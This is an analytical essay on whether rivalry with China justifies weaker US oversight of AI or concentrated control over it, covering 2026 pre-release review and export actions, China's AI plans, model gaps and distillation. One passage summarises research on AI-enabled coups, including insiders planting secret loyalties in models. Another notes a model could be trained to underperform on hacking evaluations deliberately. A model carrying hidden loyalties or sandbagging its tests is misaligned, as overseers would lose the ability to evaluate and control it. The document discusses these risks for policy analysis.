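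The second reading doesn't explain the slowdown dispute as well. If winning means having the most users, pausing training of the most powerful models for a few months shouldn't decide the contest, because companies could keep selling their existing models. Yet Trump and Bessent talked as if everything depended on staying ahead. The administration thus relied on different ideas of winning when it sold chips to China and when it rejected a slowdown.

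Someone who sincerely believes that both kinds of lead matter would still have to weigh one against the other, for example by explaining why the United States can let China have better chips but can't spend a few months on safety. Trump's officials may have such an explanation, but they didn't give one when they defended these decisions. Trade talks and a general dislike of regulation explain the combination of decisions more easily than fear of China does.

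## Has rivalry with China been used to concentrate control over AI?

Trump's officials mostly cited China when they were freeing companies from limits. But the rivalry can also be used to argue for special control over AI, which might be held by a few large companies, by the president and the agencies under him, or by a partnership in which companies build the models and officials help decide who gets them. China features heavily in the case for protecting big companies and in proposals for a government AGI project, but much less in the documents behind the powers over AI models that the government assumed in 2026.

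### National champions

A national champion is a company that a government protects because it competes abroad on the country's behalf. Facebook's leaders used this idea years before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said people worried about the size of American technology firms but also about Chinese ones, which "are not going to be broken up". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) collects these remarks and traces the argument's later use in Congress.

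In 2021 and 2022, members of Congress were pushing four antitrust bills aimed at the largest online platforms. The best known, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have barred platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depended on them. The other bills would have made it easier for users to take their data to a competitor, restricted platforms' purchases of smaller rivals, and stopped platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. None of the bills was specifically about AI, but the few companies they targeted paid for much of the country's AI research. One argument in the companies' defence was that anyone considering "dismantling US firms that invest heavily in AI" should reconsider.

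The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper in September 2021 arguing that the bills endangered national security. The association said the bills would make it harder for companies to resist malicious activity, might force them to share data with foreign organisations, and would limit mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals.

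The complaint about data is mostly a drafting problem, since Congress could have excluded companies under foreign control. The complaint about mergers is more serious. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and gave it computing power that it could hardly have afforded alone, which is some evidence that big owners help. But OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared Google would dominate AI, and competition between the two did a lot to speed up American progress. OpenAI then needed billions of dollars from Microsoft. Size clearly helps with training large models, but it doesn't follow that a country does better with fewer large companies, or that those companies need protection from antitrust law.

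Twelve former security officials made a similar case in a letter to Congress. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Members of Congress needed to know about these ties before treating the letter as disinterested advice, though the officials could still have been right.

President Biden rejected the reasoning in a July 2021 order on competition, writing that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but more competition. China was also an awkward example of a country that spares its champions, because its government was cracking down on Alibaba and Tencent at the time. (The crackdown frightened investors and Beijing later eased it, so it isn't much of an advertisement for antitrust either.)

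A Senate committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but all four bills died at the end of the year. The AI Now Institute shows that lobbyists used the China argument, but it doesn't show that the argument decided the outcome. The companies also had many other arguments and a lot of money. The federal privacy bill that the Chamber of Commerce opposed on similar grounds also failed in 2022, partly because Californians feared it would override their own stronger law. Antitrust enforcement continued despite the argument, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

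### Public money for large-scale AI

Fear of China has also brought public money into AI, some of it intended to make the industry less concentrated. Eric Schmidt's commission warned in its final report that AI start-ups had "narrowing paths to growth" because researchers and computing power were becoming concentrated in a few firms. Officials later cited the commission when they designed the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers across the country. The AI Now Institute objects that the government would probably rent the equipment from the same cloud companies whose dominance the plan's supporters wanted to reduce.

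That seems a fair criticism, but the sums are small. The task force behind the plan asked for $2.6 billion over six years, which a large cloud company can now spend on data centres in a few weeks. The plan could hardly do much to strengthen or weaken those companies' hold on AI.

According to a later report by the AI Now Institute, companies first cited China to resist regulation and now also cite it to obtain investment, subsidies and favourable export policy. The institute thinks this could make the largest AI firms too strategically important to fail, much as governments treated some banks as too big to fail in 2008. This is a forecast of what a government would do in a crisis. The institute also concedes that limits on chip exports have hurt some big companies, including Nvidia and Oracle.

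### From a Chinese threat to a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known case for putting AGI under state control. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that once AI could improve itself, a lead of a few months could be decisive. He thought China might catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States, or by stealing the models, because American companies guarded their secrets badly.

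He thought no start-up could keep Chinese spies out, and that none should control such an important weapon. He therefore expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 and the core researchers to move to a secure site. Companies would stay involved, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. Once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on the technology.

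Only part of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on China. He also objects to letting a company's chief executive control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and he would presumably still object if China had no AI industry. He prefers the military chain of command and the constitutional checks that come with it. But Congress and the courts might learn too little about a project at a secret site to restrain it.

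*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's view that "whoever controls superintelligence will quite possibly have enough power to seize control" from forces that lack it. This is a reason to fear a Chinese lead, but if he is right, the officials running an American project would also have that power over their own country. The same paper notes that a state that wins an AI race may be unable to remain stable internally.

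In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation to Congress. It wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority for scarce supplies. China was plainly the reason, since the commission's job is to advise Congress on China. Despite its name, the project would have been a partnership with private companies, and much of the money would have gone to those already ahead. Commissioner Jacob Helberg was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and a founder of the Hill and Valley Forum.

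Neither proposal has been carried out. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project and justified partly by citing a global race for AI dominance. It is meant to give scientists AI tools, government data and supercomputers. It doesn't move the companies' work on AGI into a government project.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

The government gained real control over new models on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the order he had postponed in May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and officials would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide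 which models the framework covered, with the help of a classified process for measuring hacking ability.

Trump's main stated reason was cybersecurity. He wrote about theft by "adversaries" and "our global AI dominance", but he didn't mention China. He also wrote that nothing in the section on AI models authorised a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that he couldn't lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

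On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking, while keeping the more powerful Mythos 5 to a limited group. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which officials use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could no longer let foreign nationals, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world without a licence. It had no reliable way to tell foreign customers from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

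This time a foreign rival was a stated reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. He seems to have given little detail. Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the national security concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government separately told Anthropic that it knew of a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

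Lutnick more or less had to cite foreigners because he was using an export law. Other officials' comments suggest a wider worry. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, and those defences would be just as weak against an American hacker. Transformer infers that the government wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export controls to do it. It adds that, given the administration's bad relations with Anthropic, outsiders could not easily tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to the company. Fear of Chinese hackers was probably one reason, but there is little evidence that it was the main one.

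The legal basis was also uncertain. One export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that it covered customers who use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear.

The department first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, then withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks" and presented the change as support for American leadership in AI. By then others were using rivalry with China as an argument against the restrictions. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by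 the risk consultancy RANE, warned that limiting the release and export of American models could hand Chinese companies a victory.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, said the letter had not needed an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Another Democrat doubted that the government could compel the next company to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

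OpenAI seems to have noticed by the time of its next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, and it waited for official approval before a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that if the government punishes companies that decline its requests, a programme is voluntary in name only. The centre is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches much the same conclusion. OpenAI's explanation of the limited release, as the centre quotes it, mentions the government's request but not China.

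### A rulebook for the companies

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, the White House met with them and other large companies, including Meta and Nvidia. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined either term (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

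The secret AI review framework is the closest the United States has come to a partnership in control of AI. The government sees new models early, and the biggest companies have had a say in rules that their smaller competitors can't read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right wants the text published and that open-source developers largely missed the preview. Some of these developers fear that customers will prefer a closed model with the government's approval. But the framework could also help them, because it seems to leave out models with published weights, whose makers would then face fewer requirements.

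Rivalry with China doesn't explain the arrangement very well. Chinese companies are unlikely to volunteer their models, and the framework doesn't restrict open models after release. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese models. It might still help against Chinese hackers by giving American banks and utilities time to find flaws in their software before similar tools spread. But officials could give that reason publicly without revealing anything useful.

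Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework in August and then sued for it. The administration refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and index that officials sent on 30 October, when they withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. The framework is seven pages long, and another 28 of them are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release.

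Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also cited commercial confidentiality, the privacy of presidential and legal advice, and a law on sharing cybersecurity information. None of the grounds Bot Mutiny lists mentions China or any other rival. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether those grounds were valid.

Semafor had earlier suggested a more innocent explanation for the secrecy, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because officials were still working out how to evaluate such models. This would fit the undefined terms but is harder to reconcile with the claim of grave damage to national security.

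### What a small group could do

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, explains why control over advanced AI could be more dangerous than control over earlier technologies. People who seize power today need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, plotters would need far fewer people.

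A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a company could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which it would then pass on to the models it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade, while everyone else had weaker ones. Davidson and his co-authors want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems.

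A secret national project would make both safeguards harder to implement. Fewer outsiders could inspect the models, and no other American laboratory would have an equally good model for detecting or resisting a plot. The people in charge could easily cite rivalry with China as a reason to refuse an inspection. The voluntary framework concentrates control much less because several companies still compete. But officials help decide who gets a new model early, and the public can't see the names.

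The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but denies it to the Democratic National Committee, or who delays a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. The James Madison Institute worries that officials could demand changes to what a model tells its users. It adds that China's government can already veto what AI products say, so an American government that started with good intentions could end up resembling China's.

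These abuses are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that officials committed any of them in 2026. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models was a use of power with a thin public justification, but it hasn't been proven to be misuse. The security concern may have been genuine, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks.

Critics have also accused the companies of wanting power for themselves. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of superintelligence make themselves look indispensable, and that talk of an arms race with China turns national security into a "trump card against democratic deliberation". He describes how the arms-race argument could work but offers little evidence of its effect. His account also doesn't easily explain why executives asked the government in September 2026 to help slow them down, unless they expected to shape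 the rules.

### The case for central control

Until June 2026, American companies mostly decided for themselves whether a model was safe to release. Transformer calls the June action arbitrary but accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies shouldn't decide what risks everyone else will bear. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

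Even the flawed process of 2026 produced some accountability. Kessler had to answer questions from Congress in public, and Protect Democracy's lawsuit got officials to list the records they were withholding. Nobody can file a freedom of information request with OpenAI, and voters can't remove its board. The framework may also cover companies' internal use of their models, which outsiders rarely see. Nolan cites a report that companies would have to limit employees' access to a model during the review, which would make it harder to rely on a powerful model internally before anyone else had checked it.

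Secrecy is also useful because a rival that steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can strip out the safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that companies could not yet protect weights from the most capable state attackers and would probably need help from security agencies. A single government project would have fewer places to guard. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubted that merging the projects would clearly improve security, partly because China might try harder to steal from the one that remained.

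Protecting model weights doesn't require secret rules. Drug regulators keep manufacturers' trade secrets confidential and still publish the steps for getting a drug approved. The National Security Agency may have good reason to hide its exact tests of hacking ability, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them deliberately. But a Chinese spy would probably gain little from learning how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal.

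Several proposals would keep the government's power but open it to challenge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill that would move oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* makes a case for Senate approval of the government's own major uses of AI. The Senate already confirms the most senior officials but not ordinary employees, who can each do only limited harm. A single AI system, however, might eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies.

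## Is China racing for the same goal, and how close is it?

Whether officials want to free AI companies or control them, the rivalry argument depends on the claims that China wants what the leading American companies want and that it is close to getting it. People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for both. An excellent Chinese chatbot proves what Chinese engineers can build, but it isn't evidence of what China's leaders want AI for.

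### What the plans ask for

Much of the American alarm goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's State Council published in 2017. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Chinese leaders then understood AI mainly through particular uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. They were serious about it. China's share of the world's investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when the American share was 38%. But the plan came five years before ChatGPT, and anyone who cites it as the start of a drive for AGI is attributing a later goal to it.

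The government's most detailed current strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which it first announced in 2024. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The initiative resembles the Internet+ policy of 2015 and is meant to bring AI into existing industries, boost the economy and help with an ageing population. One target is to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). A government can meet that target with cheap, reliable models that are noticeably less capable than the best.

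In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, the planners encourage work on robots, agents and other technologies, then say the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post that quotes the original Chinese, points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The post says this is probably because the planners don't understand what AGI would mean, but they may understand it and doubt that it is near. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind.

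Other parts of the plan are more forceful. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Specialists disagree about how much weight to give such language. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing is playing it safe with AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese models were doing. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* agrees that Beijing puts wide use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier, but argues that American and European officials should still treat the plan as a warning.

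According to Transformer, Chinese policymakers see AI as something like electricity, while Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees it as unlike any other general-purpose technology. These views are closer than they sound, because a government can think AI is the most important technology of the century and still want it mainly for economic growth.

### Companies, soldiers and secrets

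The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, according to Transformer. The American pursuit of AGI also began in companies, and Washington has no AGI project of its own either, so it would be unfair to compare OpenAI's ambitions with the Chinese government's plans and conclude that only Americans are racing.

But Chinese companies have much less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a government-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A laboratory that shares their view will spend more on robots and less on larger language models.

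China's armed forces want AI too. Janes reports that the five-year plan prioritises what the military calls "intelligentised" warfare, with more autonomous systems. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In one, researchers at a military university shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could carry it and keep supporting targeting decisions after losing contact with its operators. In another, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that runs entirely inside military networks.

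These are small, specialised systems, and none of them is an attempt at AGI. They give the Pentagon good reason to worry about Chinese drones and hackers, but that worry would be just as reasonable if AGI were impossible, so they are not evidence of a race to superintelligence.

A public plan is also poor evidence about secret aims. The American government didn't announce the Manhattan Project, and a Chinese equivalent wouldn't appear in a five-year plan. But a project that big is hard to hide completely. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that Americans were working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing papers on fission.

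The corresponding signs in China would be scientists ceasing to publish and the state taking control of computing power. Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power, and Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their best models, which the government would presumably stop if it thought they were close to a decisive weapon.

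All this evidence is about the present, and China's AI policy has changed often. Singer and Sheehan divide the policy since 2017 into four periods. The government first encouraged companies, then cracked down on them, then relaxed its controls, and after DeepSeek's success in 2025 had to decide again how to treat them. A government that changes direction every two or three years could decide to pursue AGI well before its current five-year plan ends.

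### How far behind are the models?

The best recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. He took the score of the best model with downloadable weights and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

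The gap varies a lot. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because Moonshot had published nothing better. A new Chinese release would shrink it immediately. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind since January 2026.

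The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's October 2026 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a separate Epoch index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older Chinese models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. So the Chinese models are probably catching up on the skill that most worries security officials.

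A Chinese model can do harm even if it is six months behind American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

These comparisons count only models that the public can use, and American companies often have better ones in private. Anthropic's Mythos was already worrying officials in May 2026, while it was still unreleased, and a lag measured from public releases would not have included it. A Chinese company may also have a closed or unreleased model that is better than Kimi, so the comparisons could overstate the American lead. The private gap is probably wider than the public one, because American companies have more computing power to train hidden models, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

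The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and its scores will then overstate its ability. If the same is true of the newer indexes, the Chinese models are more than three or four months behind in ordinary use.

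David Sacks's June 2026 estimate that the United States was six to nine months ahead therefore looks a little high for general ability but reasonable for hacking. Alexandr Wang's description of the two countries as "neck-and-neck" in April 2025 was easier to defend at the time, because the same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 that January.

### Chips and money

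Scores also leave out how many copies of a model a country can run. Two countries might have equally good models, but the one with more chips can serve more customers, run more experiments and set more AI agents to work on the next model. The American advantage here is much larger than three months. Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist, describes American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

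That advantage is hard to turn into an estimate of the lead. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that Moonshot was "going toe to toe with Anthropic and OpenAI with far, far fewer resources". Its Kimi K3 model ranked third on one leading index in mid-2026. If money and chips translated directly into test scores, Moonshot should have been years behind, so either Chinese engineers are very efficient or something else is making up the difference.

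### Copying from the leader

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from American models since late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and said it made training a leading model much faster and cheaper.

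Distillation is legal and common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters investigation, describes a small-scale example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A single expensive answer from an American model could then permanently improve a Chinese one.

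People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation, and Lambert thinks distillation contributed little, if anything, to that model. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

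Some of the dates in the agencies' account don't fit. They say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. Those two American models could have helped with later versions, but not with R1, which shocked American investors. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for only about a month by late July, when Moonshot was already denying that it had copied its new model. Moonshot could have collected useful examples for the last stage of training in that time, but Fable 5 can hardly have been the foundation of Kimi K3.

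This suggests that "core" is too strong a word, at least for the two best-known models. It doesn't clear the companies, and the agencies may have evidence they didn't publish.

How much Chinese companies rely on distilling American models affects whether they could overtake American companies. Suppose they could improve only through distillation, and needed three months each time. They would stay about three months behind however fast the Americans went, and if the Americans stopped, they would catch up in three months and then stop too. The Shanghai researchers similarly worried that too much distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on breakthroughs by others. If distillation helps only a little, Chinese companies could keep improving without an American model to copy, and might overtake American companies that stopped.

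So an official who says China is close mainly because it copies has a harder time arguing that a pause would let China win. Even then, China wouldn't depend entirely on copying, since developers keep what they have already learned, and a company could use distillation to get close and its own research to go further. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips, as AsiaOne reports. Chinese leaders don't seem very troubled by dependence on distillation. USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026) notes that they have pressed AI companies to use Chinese chips but have not pressed them as hard over training methods.

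### Is the race a fiction?

The strongest statement of the sceptical view is *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh blames Americans for the story that China is racing to superintelligence and world domination. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it. They add that China's leaders hadn't made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a huge state investment in it. On this view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the Chinese threat to justify their own speed.

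He calls the fiction dangerous because it could lead governments to take risks they would otherwise refuse. If officials believe a rival is about to gain permanent control of the world, they may accept a serious chance of losing control of AI to stop the rival. They will also see less point in negotiating with a country they think is trying to win outright.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that China's leaders had not moved toward a race. Beijing has since put general AI into its five-year plan and promised extraordinary measures. The new wording is a small step in that direction, but it is too vague to show that China's leaders have joined a race.

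A deeper objection is that the government's intentions may not matter much. If AGI comes from steadily improving commercial models, a Chinese company that is three or four months behind could get there three or four months late, even if the government had never asked for it. The government could then take control of the result. A shortage of chips might prevent this, but Chinese officials losing interest in AGI would not. Ó hÉigeartaigh would presumably reply that one company running a few months behind is very different from the national campaign for world domination that American executives keep describing.

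There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is trying to win a race to superintelligence, so "fiction" seems the right word for that claim. It seems wrong for the wider rivalry, because there is plenty of public evidence that Chinese companies are trying to match the best American models and that the Chinese military is putting AI into weapons.

### Can the warning create the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, had already warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could bring one about. American leaders say China is racing, so they speed up their own companies and try to hold China back. Chinese leaders see this and conclude that the United States is trying to keep them down permanently. They put more money into AI and worry less about safety, and Americans then point to the new spending as proof that they were right. This can happen without either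 government lying. It is a security dilemma, except that the first move may be a response to something the rival wasn't doing.

The clearest test since then, though a partial one, came after the American chip controls of October 2022. Singer and Sheehan write that the controls seemed at the time to threaten the survival of Chinese AI, although stockpiled chips and Nvidia's redesigned ones later softened the effect. In April 2023, Chinese regulators published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which was impossible in practice. After companies and scholars objected, the regulators issued a much softer version in July. China relaxed its rules partly because it feared falling behind the United States, much as the theory predicts.

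But other causes mattered more than American talk of a race. ChatGPT came out a month after the chip controls and showed Chinese leaders that their companies were behind. China's economy was also in trouble, with youth unemployment above 21% by June 2023. A government in that position would have wanted to help its technology companies even if no American had mentioned a race.

China's drive to make its own chips fits the theory better, because a country that can't buy chips has a reason to make them. But the American export controls strengthened an ambition China already had. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that the 15th Five-Year Plan is the first since the controls, but that official plans to advance in high technology go back decades. China's 2017 AI plan also came before most American warnings about an AI race, so some of the alarm was a reaction to China's announced goals.

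The prediction has mostly failed so far for AGI. American companies and commentators have talked about a race for years, and some Americans have called for a Manhattan Project to win it. Beijing doesn't appear to have started a comparable project, though it should have by now if talk alone were enough. Perhaps Chinese leaders don't take superintelligence seriously enough to be frightened by American talk about it. In that case the prediction could still come true later, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

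American talk of a race also has smaller effects in China that a search for a Chinese Manhattan Project would miss. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark at a conference is thin evidence, but it describes how such talk would first do harm, by weakening the more cautious side in an argument it is already losing.

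Someone can accept all this and still want to race because they expect the United States to win. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, a 2024 essay, grants that beating China to AGI would be easy if only one side were racing. It then asks what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two while the loser caught up. To keep its advantage permanently, the United States would have to stop China from ever building AGI, and few people who call for a race explain how.

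## If the threat is real, does weaker oversight follow?

Even if China's government is hostile and wants the most capable AI, and its companies are only a few months behind, anyone arguing for weaker oversight still has to show that oversight would make the United States lose its lead. They also have to show that losing the lead would be worse than the harm the oversight would prevent.

### The case for speed

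In his 2024 essay on the "entente" strategy, Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one) on powerful AI". A strategy that needs only a temporary lead is much easier to defend than one that needs a permanent lead. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage and attacks it, writing that "the only winners will be machines" if the United States fights China in a race to AGI.

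Amodei has since become more emphatic about the stakes. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

Vice President JD Vance made a more commercial case at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He thought countries would win it by building things such as power plants and chip factories, and argued that light regulation had attracted the money to build them. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, quotes his estimate that more than half of the $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States. He added that this didn't mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) notes in *Vance Outlines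 an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that in military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

David Sacks stresses how short the lead is. In June 2026 he said that "every month counts" and that the country could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", as Moriarty reported. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine.

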